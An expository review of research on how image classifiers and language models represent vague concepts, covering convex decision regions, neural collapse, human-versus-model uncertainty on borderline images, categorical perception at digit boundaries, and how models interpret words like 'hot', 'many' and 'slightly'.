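A feature's strength also depends on the sentence. The bird feature may activate to different degrees for a robin in a field guide and a robin on a Christmas card, though both are equally birds. Averaging over many neutral sentences would reduce this problem, and adding up the general feature and the species features would reduce absorption. The 324 borderline items in the Princeton data would be a demanding test of the resulting measure, because typicality alone predicts human verdicts on them with a correlation of 0.85. The measure would give an overseer new information only if it predicted the model's own yes-or-no answers on those items better than the published typicality ratings do.

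## Image categories as regions in a network's activation space

A direction in activation space can rank animals by how bird-like they are, but a classifier also needs a cutoff between birds and other animals. The points it labels "bird" fill a region of that space, and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a theory about what shape such regions should have. Image classifiers are good for testing the theory because some photograph collections record how ten or even fifty people labelled the same picture. Researchers can therefore compare the edge of a region with the cases that people found doubtful.

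### Concepts as convex regions

According to Gärdenfors, people represent things as points in conceptual spaces. The dimensions of a space are qualities, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, and similar things lie close together. *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* explains that researchers usually build such a space by collecting many similarity judgements, then using a statistical procedure to place the items so that the distances between them fit the judgements.

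Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions of these spaces. Natural concepts are, roughly, those that many languages have a word for and that people pick up without much teaching. A region is convex if, for any two points x and y in it, it also contains every point

z = t·x + (1 − t)·y, with t between 0 and 1

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a crescent isn't. The category "red" is convex because every shade on the straight line between two reds is also red. "Red or green" isn't convex, because the line from a red to a green passes through colours that are neither.

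The idea fits Rosch's findings on typicality. Suppose each category has a best example, and people assign every item to the category whose best example is nearest. The items nearer to one best example than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so each category is the region enclosed by its flat boundaries with the others, and such a region is always convex. Conversely, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) argue in *Spaces in the Brain* that some members of a convex region should be better examples than others, because some points are more central.

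Distances between concepts may not be stable. *What Homophones Say about Words* gives the example of a Ferrari, which is more like a Volkswagen Beetle than like a diamond, unless they are being compared on price. Giving one dimension more weight stretches the space along that dimension. Straight lines stay straight, so a convex concept stays convex, but an item's nearest neighbours can change, and a borderline item can become closer to a different best example.

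### Measuring convexity in a trained network

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, turned the definition into two measurements and made both for each class at each layer. A class's region is the set of points that the model assigns to that class, correctly or not.

To measure Euclidean convexity, they pick two inputs that the model puts in the same class and mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They feed each point through the remaining layers and record the resulting label. If seven of the ten points get the same label as the two ends, the pair scores 0.7. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

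Real data may lie on a curved surface within the activation space, and a straight line between two points can leave it. For graph convexity, the researchers therefore link each data point to its ten nearest neighbours and look for the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of the path's intermediate points that belong to the class. It is 1 if a single link joins the two members and 0 if no path connects them.

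A small example with six photographs, whose activations have only two coordinates, shows how the measures can differ. The network labels four of them cats, A (0, 1), B (1, 1), C (5, 1) and D (6, 1), and two of them dogs, E (2, −1) and F (4, −1). Its later layers output "cat" whenever the second coordinate is above 0. That coordinate is 1 for all four cats and for every point on a line between them, so the Euclidean score is 1. The graph links each photograph to its two nearest neighbours. This links A to B and C to D, but every path from A or B to C or D runs through both dogs. Two of the six pairs of cats therefore score 1 and the other four score 0, so the average graph score is 0.33.

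A fifth cat at (3, 1.5) would have B and C as its nearest neighbours. It would open a path that runs entirely through cats, raising the graph score to 1 without any change to the network. A graph score therefore depends partly on which photographs the researcher happened to collect.

### Convexity in five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues applied both measures to five networks that had first learned from unlabelled data. To get class labels from these pretrained networks, they froze each one and trained only a linear layer on top of it. They then compared each pretrained network with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labels had also adjusted the network itself.

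| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 47% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 72% | 77% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% | 69% | 5% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85% | 93.5% | 13% |

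All the convexity scores were well above those for random labels, and fine-tuning generally raised them. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4 per cent in the pretrained network and 98.9 per cent in the fine-tuned one. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity in the pretrained network rose from about 80 per cent at the first layer measured to 100 per cent at the last. In the pretrained text network, graph convexity was roughly constant from layer to layer, while Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half.

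The 100 per cent at the last layer follows from how these classifiers are built. Their final step computes a score for each class that is linear in the activations, then picks the class with the highest score. Halfway between two points in activation space, each class's score is the average of its scores at those points. If "cat" scores higher than "dog" at both points, it must also score higher halfway between them. The support for the theory therefore comes only from the graph scores and from earlier layers, where nothing forces the regions to be convex.

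The researchers also asked whether classes that were more convex before fine-tuning had higher accuracy afterwards. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Convexity therefore accounts for only 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy, although the researchers call the association strong. Their stated uncertainty, ±0.06, is about what a thousand classes would give, so nearly all of the evidence probably comes from ImageNet. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, suggested in a university news article by Jensen (2025) that convexity could indicate how well a model will learn a particular task, but a correlation this weak is not much help in predicting the accuracy of any single class.

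Convexity also doesn't guarantee a human-like arrangement of concepts. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that more convex vision networks tended to match human similarity judgements better. But when fine-tuning made a network more convex, the match did not consistently improve.

### What convexity says about an image near the edge

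Because category regions are convex at the last layer, an overseer can be sure that if the network classifies two images as cats, it will also classify as a cat any image whose activation there lies on the straight line between theirs. For that image, the score for "cat" will exceed the next-highest score by at least as much as it does for the less certain of the two original images.

This guarantee covers few new images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and 50 points span at most 49 dimensions. The activations of the network that Tětková and colleagues used have 768 coordinates, so a new photograph will almost never lie exactly between the known ones. Borderline photographs are also the most likely to lie outside the known examples, on the side facing another class.

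Convexity also does not determine where the boundary is. If the cut-off for "cat" in the toy example is raised from 0 to 0.9, both regions are still convex and all the original photographs keep their labels, but a new photograph at (3, 0.5) changes from cat to dog. As in the example of the two Gaussians, two networks could give the same label to every clear case and still give different labels to this photograph.

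### Neural collapse

Training can also remove the gradation inside a region. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this effect in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If training continues after a network already labels all its training images correctly, the last-layer activations of each class converge towards their average. The class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. Measured from their common centre, the cosine between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For ten classes, that is about −0.11.

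The training objective causes this. Networks usually learn by minimizing −log p, where p is the probability they give to the correct label. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 still lowers this quantity, so training keeps pushing images away from the boundary long after the network labels them correctly. A robin and a penguin that are both labeled "bird" have the same target, so the objective doesn't reward the network for keeping them apart.

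After a complete collapse, the robin and the penguin would have identical activations at the last layer. Any probe's score w·a would be the same for both, so no probe could show which is the more typical bird. Differences in similarity between classes would also be lost, because all classes would be equally far apart. People who hesitate over a photograph of a cat are more likely to call it a dog than a truck, but the cat point would be as far from the dog point as from the truck point.

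A single point is also perfectly convex, so convexity can rise after fine-tuning even if gradation is lost. But real networks only approach this limit. Images outside the training data scatter more widely, and earlier layers can keep distinctions that the last layer has lost. The best way to judge how much gradation remains in practice is to compare a network's uncertainty on new images with human votes.

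### Human votes on small photographs

The standard dataset for this comparison is CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The images are colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. CIFAR-10H contains more than 511,000 labels, 47 to 63 per image, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

Much of the doubt in CIFAR-10H comes from unclear photographs rather than vague concepts. "Cat" and "dog" have hardly any borderline cases between them, and most of the doubtful images are only relative borderline cases, since a sharper photograph would usually show which animal it is. Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) points to a picture of a cat in someone's arms that divided the annotators even though it doesn't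 look ambiguous.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared human votes with the outputs of eight networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet). They fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10's training images, which have one label each. They repeated the experiment with FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten people had labelled each face with one of eight expressions, and the networks learned from the majority label. Expressions are closer to truly fuzzy concepts than CIFAR-10's categories are, since a sharper photograph wouldn't always settle whether a face is sad or neutral.

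To measure doubt, the researchers used entropy:

H = −(1/log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the share of votes for class i, or the probability that a network assigns to it. H is 0 when one class gets everything and 1 when all classes get equal shares. A 60–40 split between two of ten classes gives H = 0.29.

The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and was higher for faces than for CIFAR-10H. Measures of disagreement among the eight networks correlated only slightly more strongly with human disagreement. So a network's confidence contains some information about whether people will disagree on an image, but an overseer who used it to find such images would miss many of them.

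Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often each group was unanimous. (The first, second and fourth figures for CIFAR-10H follow from their totals by subtraction.)

| Share of test images | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, networks unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People divided, networks divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

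They treat the 50.4 per cent as a critical failure, because the networks decide unanimously where people see ambiguity. But an image counts as dividing people if just one of about 51 voters dissents. If every voter, human or machine, dissented at random 2 per cent of the time, a panel of 51 would be unanimous on 36 per cent of images and a panel of eight on 85 per cent. The actual figures were 35.7 and 83.5 per cent, so the difference in panel size could account for almost the whole gap.

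The faces are better evidence because the two panels, ten people and eight networks, are similar in size. The people were unanimous on 28 per cent of the faces and the networks on 56 per cent. With only eight people, the human figure would rise to about 36 per cent at most, so the networks do agree with each other more than the people do on these faces.

The networks still tend, to some extent, to disagree on the same images as people do. On CIFAR-10H, the networks split on 7 per cent of the images on which people were unanimous and 22 per cent of those on which people disagreed. For faces, the figures were 19 and 54 per cent. A split among the networks is therefore a useful warning that a face is a borderline case, since people had disagreed about 88 per cent of the faces that split the networks. Agreement among the networks is much less informative, because people had disagreed about 59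 per cent of the faces on which all eight networks agreed, compared with 72 per cent of faces overall.

### Do separately trained networks split on the same images?

The LessWrong commenter who predicted that networks would disagree about edge cases of "tree" was partly right. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks were not unanimous on 16.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images and 43.7 per cent of the faces, and disagreements were about three times as common where people also disagreed.

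But all eight networks gave the same label to 56 per cent of the faces. The two MobileNets each classified about 78 per cent correctly, and if all eight networks were that accurate and made their mistakes independently, they would all be right on only 14 per cent. Their mistakes must therefore fall largely on the same faces. When the networks disagreed, it was mostly between pairs of expressions that people also confuse, such as sadness and neutral.

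This test is easier than the one the commenter had in mind because, within each experiment, all eight networks were fine-tuned on the same images with the same labels, although their architectures differed. Networks trained on different images could diverge more, especially if different annotators had labelled the images.

### Images made on the boundary

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce ambiguous handwritten digits. They steered it either towards images for which a classifier gives equal probabilities to two digits, such as 3 and 7, or towards images that one classifier labels a 3 and another labels a 7, both with high confidence. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting.

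These generated digits are closer to absolute borderline cases than a blurred cat is, because there is no writer to ask which digit was meant, as there would be with a real scrawl.

After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or about six per image. People clearly disagreed about more than half of the images. For close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Not all of these images were ambiguous, because for some of them nearly everyone chose the same digit. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), which reports a related experiment with faces, also found that people interpreted images in different ways when the images were ambiguous to networks.

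A network's boundary can therefore help to find images that people disagree about, but it doesn't predict well how much they disagree, at least before further training. For VGG, an image classifier, the correlation between the network's entropy and human entropy was only 0.08 across these digits. The correlation may be low partly because the images were chosen to lie near classifiers' boundaries, which left out the easy cases that would have raised it.

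Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on a mix of ordinary digits and human answers to the generated ones. On images held back from training, the correlation rose to 0.74, which is high given that six answers per image give only a noisy measure of human entropy. Accuracy on ordinary digits did not fall. Further fine-tuning on one participant's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about 5 percentage points, mainly on the most ambiguous images.

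*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training labels affect how networks arrange images. The experiment used CIFAR-S, for which annotators had given probabilities for the one or two classes they thought most likely and ruled out impossible ones. One set of networks trained on the full distributions, known as soft labels, and another on only the most popular class for each image. The networks trained on soft labels placed the images that people found uncertain in a region of low confidence. This pattern was weaker in the other networks, which arranged images more arbitrarily.

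If an image's target is 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities. This places the image between the two classes, where the log of the odds is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label changes the target to 100 per cent cat, so training pushes the image towards the same point as every other image labelled cat. Collecting several human votes per training image can make the network's margin follow human doubt much more closely, though it costs several times as much.

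### Vectors built from the edges of two classes

Researchers can also use the shape of the boundary to find better directions. The difference between two class averages gives a photograph deep inside a class as much weight as one at its edge. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only points at the edges. It pairs points that face each other across the boundary, matching a point with its nearest neighbour in the opposite class only if the point is itself the nearest neighbour of some point in that class. It then computes the direction from one point to the other in each pair and finds the single vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these directions.

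In the toy example with four cats and two dogs, the pairs are B with E and C with F. The directions from dog to cat are (−1, 2) and (1, 2), so the boundary vector points straight up, at right angles to the boundary. The difference between the cat and dog averages points the same way. If we add a cat far to the right, at (12, 1), that difference becomes (1.8, 2), a tilt of 42 degrees. The boundary vector stays the same because the new cat isn't directly across the boundary from any dog.

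Walker compared boundary vectors with concept activation vectors, which come from a linear classifier trained on all the points of the two classes. The test network was a small handwritten-digit classifier with 64 activations at the layer studied. In almost all cases, moving the activations along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit faster than moving them along the concept activation vector. It also suppressed the original digit more strongly. A smaller shift along the boundary vector was enough to change the network's classification from 0 to 2, even for zeros far from the boundary. This suggests that the boundary vector was not merely fitted to a few unusual points.

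Boundary vectors also combined more consistently than concept activation vectors. The vector from one digit to a second plus the vector from the second to a third should resemble the vector from the first to the third, and this happened much more often with boundary vectors. In a larger network for CIFAR-10 images, however, the number of facing pairs fell from layer to layer, so the vectors for later layers are based on less data.

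These are mainly gains in control. A boundary vector lacks the constant b that sets where a probe's label changes, so it shows which way to push a doubtful digit to make it more like a 2 but doesn't show which label the network will give it. Walker also built the digit vectors only from images the network had classified correctly, which leaves out some of the most doubtful ones. A natural next test would be whether adding a cut-off to the boundary vector lets it predict the network's labels for Wei and colleagues' ambiguous digits better than an ordinary probe does.

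## Quantities with a verbal cut-off: hot, many, slightly

Words such as "hot", "many" and "slightly" apply to things we can measure or count. A researcher can, for example, plot a model's response against the temperature of a room and see where the response changes and how abruptly. There is no similar scale for "furniture". The words are still fuzzy, because knowing that a room is exactly 24 °C doesn't settle whether it is hot.

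### Categorical perception

A speech synthesizer can turn the syllable "ba" into "da" in equal physical steps, but listeners hear a fairly abrupt switch. They also find it easier to tell a "ba" from a "da" than to tell two versions of "ba" apart, even when the physical difference is the same. Psychologists call it categorical perception when items are easier to tell apart if a category boundary runs between them. Since the first speech experiments in 1957, they have also found it for colours, musical intervals and pictures of one familiar face morphing into another.

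Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, gave a mathematical reason to expect the same effect in trained networks. They assume that a network's internal responses are slightly noisy. Noise does the most harm near a boundary, where a small error can change the category, so a network with limited precision does best to concentrate it there. To measure how fast the category changes at a point x on the scale, they use a quantity called the categorical Fisher information:

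F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

The sum runs over the categories y. P(y|x) is the probability that an item at x belongs to category y, and P′ is the rate at which that probability changes with x. A second quantity, F_code(x), measures how strongly the network's activations respond to a small change in x. In a wide network, noise destroys roughly this much information about the category:

½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) p(x) dx

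where p(x) is how common items at x are. To keep the loss small, F_code has to be large wherever F_cat is large. Under one kind of limit on how much information the network can carry, the best solution is F_code = F_cat. The distance between the activations of two neighbouring items grows with the square root of F_code, so the network stretches the scale near the boundary and compresses it elsewhere.

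In the earlier example of two Gaussians, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)), F_cat is 16 × P × (1 − P). It is 4 at the boundary, 0.28 at x = 1 and 0.005 at x = 2. If F_code matches F_cat, a small step at the boundary moves the activations about 4 times as far as the same step at x = 1, and about 27 times as far as at x = 2.

Replacing the 4 in the exponent with a smaller number k makes the boundary fuzzier. The greatest stretch is then k/2, and the width of the stretched zone is proportional to 1/k. The distances along the whole scale add up to π for any k, so a fuzzy boundary stretches the scale by the same total amount as a sharp one, but spreads the stretching over a wider zone. With k = 1, the greatest stretch is a quarter of what it is with k = 4, and the stretched zone is four times as wide.

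Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the theory on image classifiers. They generated a series of images that changed smoothly from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images were about equal inside the network. After training, the distances peaked clearly at the decision boundary. Across many such series, the peak was more pronounced in deeper layers. In a network for cats and dogs, the early layers responded mostly to visible changes, such as a tongue appearing, while the last hidden layer separated neighbouring images almost only when they were on opposite sides of the boundary.

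*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) showed that F_cat peaks exactly at the boundary if both categories are equally spread out, but slightly to one side if they aren't.

All these networks had learned to name the category. A language model learns to predict the next word, so training should stretch its temperature scale around "hot" only as far as this improves prediction.

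### A jump at 10 and at 100

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for the same stretching in six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, after preregistering the hypotheses and analysis. The main boundaries were between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. For comparison, Cacioli also tested temperatures, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C.

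The method, representational similarity analysis, compares patterns of distances. For the boundary at 10, Cacioli put each whole number from 4 to 20 into four sentences and averaged the model's activations, or hidden states, over the four, which gave one point per number at each layer. The 17 points form 136 pairs, and the cosine distance between the points in a pair measures how differently the model represents the two numbers.

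Cacioli then compared these distances with the predictions of two models. In the smooth model, the distance between numbers a and b is |log a − log b|, so it depends only on their ratio. The jump model adds 1.0 to that distance if the boundary lies between a and b. With natural logarithms, 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart in the smooth model and 1.11 apart in the jump model, while 10 and 20 are 0.69 apart in both, so the two models rank these pairs in opposite orders. The better model is the one whose ranking of all the pairs correlates more closely with the network's.

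The table shows how much higher the correlation was for the jump model than for the smooth model, averaged over the middle layers. A negative number means the smooth model did better. The last column shows whether the language model could classify numbers as having one digit or two. Instruct models, unlike base models, have had extra training to follow instructions.

| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Hot/cold | Reports the category? |
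|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | −0.062 | No |
| Llama 3 8B, base | +0.032 | +0.305 | −0.069 | Not testable |
| Mistral 7B | +0.060 | +0.268 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.063 | +0.279 | −0.027 | Yes, at 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.035 | +0.162 | −0.009 | Yes, at 11–12 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | −0.039 | No |

At both digit boundaries, the jump model did better than the smooth model at every middle layer in all six models. It did worse around 15, where nothing changes, and only slightly better around 150 (+0.012 to +0.042).

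The effect at 100 looks many times larger than the effect at 10, partly because of the choice of numbers. Between 4 and 20, numbers differ so much in size that size alone accounts for most of the distances. The smooth model's best correlations there were 0.60 to 0.93, so adding a jump could improve them only a little. Between 70 and 130, they were only 0.14 to 0.44.

The effect at 10 is easier to judge from single steps. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step elsewhere, while the step at 15 was close to the average. Whether a pair straddled the boundary also explained an extra 5 to 27 per cent of the variation in distances after accounting for size.

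### Why hot and cold showed no jump

Cacioli concludes that the jump comes from how the numbers are written, and that learning the words "hot" and "cold" isn't enough to produce one. For most of the models, the written form changes at the boundary. Gemma and Qwen, for example, encode "9" as one token (the unit of text a model processes) and "10" as two.

This explanation is hard to apply to Llama. Llama reads "9" and "10" as one token each, and these reach the network as arbitrary code numbers, 24 and 605. Cacioli infers that the change in characters must be sufficient, but the network receives only the codes, not the characters. It must have learned from text that 10 behaves differently from 9, perhaps because people use single-digit and two-digit numbers in different ways. Llama's jump is therefore evidence that it learned something, though not necessarily the category "two-digit number".

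The result for hot and cold is also weaker than it looks. A fuzzy boundary should produce a wide swell, while the jump model predicts an abrupt step at one temperature. The test temperatures ran from −20 to 100 °C, and any jumps where the number of digits changed or a minus sign appeared would count against a model with a single jump at 22 °C. The paper also doesn't explain how the smooth model handled temperatures below zero, which have no logarithm.

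As a control, Cacioli placed an imaginary boundary at 43 °C, where no common word changes. In four of the six models, the jump model did less badly at 22 °C than at 43 °C. The difference was largest in Qwen, which scored −0.009 at 22 °C and −0.063 at 43 °C. This could be a weak effect of the boundary between hot and cold, or a result of using different temperatures for the two tests. Cacioli also warns against reading too much into the result, because "hot" and "cold" depend so much on context. In a fairer test, people would label the same temperatures in the same sentences, and researchers would use their answers to predict the swell and then check whether it appears in the models.

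The digit boundaries reveal little about fuzzy concepts, because every whole number has a definite number of digits and no whole number lies between 9 and 10. The jump between those two numbers shows that a network can mark a sharp boundary very clearly, but not how it treats borderline cases.

### Reporting the category, and pushing on it

Even with a boundary this sharp, the internal measurements did not predict how the models would answer questions about it. Cacioli asked the five instruct models to choose between labels such as "one digit" and "two digits", and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second. Gemma switched exactly at 10, and Qwen one or two numbers later. Llama's answers changed gradually but never crossed the halfway point, while Mistral and Phi gave no usable signal. Phi had the largest boundary effect in its activations, so an overseer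 relying on them would have expected clear answers from it.

The question format may have caused some of these failures. Phi also performed at chance when Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, so its answers to the digit question are weak evidence about what it has learned. Llama's failure is better evidence, because it got at least 99.9 per cent of the comparisons right in a similar format and still could not sort the numbers by digit count.

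Cacioli also tested whether Llama uses the boundary. Cacioli used a probe to find the direction in activation space that separates numbers below 10 from the rest, then added this direction to the activations at one layer while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. Cacioli measured how much this changed the model's confidence, defined as the gap between its scores for the two answers. Without the intervention, the average gap was 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary and 7.77 for pairs on the same side.

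| Layer | Change from the category direction | Change from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. It had almost no effect in the later layers, where the jump is clearest. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most legible structure isn't the one that affects the model's output.

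That may be right, but the random directions also had much less effect in later layers. The strength of the push depended on the probe and could differ between layers, so weaker pushes may explain some of the decline. Compared with random directions, the category direction was 70 times as effective at layer 5 and 11 to 34 times as effective from layer 16 to layer 23. The experiment measured the effect on confidence about size, not on the digit-count label that Llama had failed to give, so it doesn't show whether the direction controls any judgment about the category.

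### Temperature words, one degree at a time

A model's answers can directly show the gradation in "hot" and "cold". In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested RoBERTa-large, a language model from before the chatbot era that had been further trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They paired sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and "It is warm in the living room", and recorded the probability the model assigned to the second following from the first. They varied the temperature, unit, location and adjective to produce 13,410 sentence pairs.

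| Statement | Freezing | Cold | Cool | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees in the bedroom | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 70 degrees in the living room | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.713 |

At 70 degrees, the scores for "cool", "warm" and "hot" add up to more than 2.5, so they can't be the shares of people who would choose each word as the best description. They could be the shares who would accept each word separately, but few people would call a living room at 70 °F hot.

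Misra and Rayz also tested a rule from fuzzy logic in which "very" squares the degree of membership, so someone who is tall to degree 0.8 is very tall to degree 0.64. They raised the scores for "warm" to various powers and found that a power of about 2 came closest to the scores for "hot", as if "hot" meant "very warm". But the individual scores were noisy. In the living-room example, the "warm" score has to be raised to a power of about 3.3 to match the "hot" score. The colder words did not follow the pattern.

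The model also made mistakes unrelated to vagueness. At 50 °C it leaned more towards "cold" than "hot". When the statement gave no unit, its answers resembled those for Fahrenheit, which Misra and Rayz attribute to American text in its training data. RoBERTa is far weaker than current systems, so its errors are mostly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it produces a curve for each word, which researchers could compare with one from human answers.

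The one-degree steps resemble the series in the sorites, or heap, paradox. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) gives a version for height, from 2.5 metres down to 10 millimetres in one-millimetre steps. RoBERTa judged each sentence pair separately, so it did not have to keep each answer consistent with the previous one. A proper sorites test would present the whole series to a model in one conversation.

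No one seems to have published such a test on recent language models yet, but it would be simple to design. The researcher would run the series down from a clearly tall person and up from a clearly short one. If the model's earlier answers didn't affect its later ones, its answer would change at about the same height both ways. If the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier answers, it would keep answering "tall" for longer on the way down and "not tall" for longer on the way up. The gap between the two switching points would measure how much the order of the questions matters.

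### Few and many

Unlike the temperature study, research on "few" and "many" includes a human comparison. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, collected 20,300 ratings from 203 English speakers for 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of a particular kind. Participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image". Average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose smoothly with the number of objects, while those for "few", "a few" and "some" fell. Object size had a much smaller effect. Together, the number of objects, their size, the quantifier and differences between participants explained about half the variation in the ratings.

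Wong and colleagues then ran three tests on five models that take both images and text. One was a production test, in which they asked each model to describe the quantity of apples in the image and recorded the probability it gave to each statement. Another was a multiple-choice test, in which they presented all the statements together and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

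| Model | "Few", production | "Few", multiple choice | "Many", production | "Many", multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | −0.18 | not tested | 0.14 | not tested |
| InstructBLIP | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.28 |

Each combination of image and statement had only about three human ratings, so the ratings were noisy and even a perfect model would not have reached a correlation of 1. But InstructBLIP hardly distinguished between the quantifiers, so noise doesn't explain its low correlations. Molmo responded to "many" in the wrong direction when producing statements but in the right direction when choosing between them. Most of the models also showed different patterns when asked to describe the image instead of the amount, and these patterns no longer resembled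 the human ratings.

In the remaining test, which was the closest to the human task, the models were asked to rate each statement from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP generally failed to give a number. Most of the other three models' ratings were at or near the ends of the scale. These three rarely accepted "few", and the two LLaVA models accepted "some" whatever the number of objects, perhaps because they treated it as "at least one". Wong and colleagues found that the ratings were unrelated to the probabilities the same models had given to the same statements in the production test. An overseer therefore can't learn when one of these models will use "many" by asking it whether "many" would be accurate.

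The contrast with human gradation may not hold for individuals, because the smooth human curves are averages and could come from people who each switch abruptly but at different points. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found a similar contrast in a different task, in which people and a language model judged someone's ability from sentences with "even" or "only". "Even Tom solved it" suggests that Tom isn't very able, while "Only Tom solved it" suggests the opposite. Both drew these inferences, but the gap in ratings between the two kinds of sentence was 3.58 points for the model and 2.20 for people. The model gave every "only" sentence the highest possible rating, while people's responses were more graded.

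### Slightly, substantially, drastically

A model that controls software has to turn vague words into actions, whereas rating "many" at 90 instead of 70 may have no consequences. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model managed a simulated organization that divided its working time among three tasks. It received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the new share through a software tool. Tabach tried ten intensity words, 30 times each.

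| Word | Typical share for innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60–65% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model distinguished weak words from strong ones but not "slightly" from "somewhat". "Moderately" produced the lowest value, possibly because the model interpreted it as advice to keep the amount moderate. With more random sampling, the ten words produced six typical values instead of five, and their order stayed much the same.

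Tabach suggests that 50 per cent may be a hedge. Some of the doubt came from missing information, because these instructions didn't mention the current share, and a person would also have had to guess the starting point for "slightly more". Tabach didn't try an instruction without an intensity word, so 50 per cent may also be the model's default for "more".

In the second part of the experiment, the instruction stated the starting share, which ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. In separate analyses, the starting share explained 78 per cent of the variance in the new share, and the word explained 8 per cent. Because the new share depends on the old one even when an assistant follows the word perfectly, these figures are weak evidence for Tabach's conclusion that the current state outweighs the word. For example, an assistant could always add 1 percentage point for the weakest word, 2 for the next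 and so on, up to 10 for the strongest. The word alone would determine how much it added, but the starting share would still explain 99 per cent of the variance in its answers across Tabach's ten starting points.

The size of the change is better evidence. When innovation started at 0 or 5 per cent, strong words led to shares about 40 points higher than weak words did. When it started at 50 per cent, the gap was only 5 points. At 75 per cent, the current state overrode the word, and all ten words typically produced a new share of 80 per cent. The model could still have raised the share further for "drastically", so the limit of 100 per cent doesn't explain why the words became interchangeable.

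At 89 per cent, the model raised the share by a small amount every time for the five weaker words. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never used the tool and usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100 per cent. It also declined to act in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically", but in only 2 of 30 with "drastically", where it typically raised the share to 91.2 per cent. Tabach suggests that the model took "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", an instruction it could still follow.

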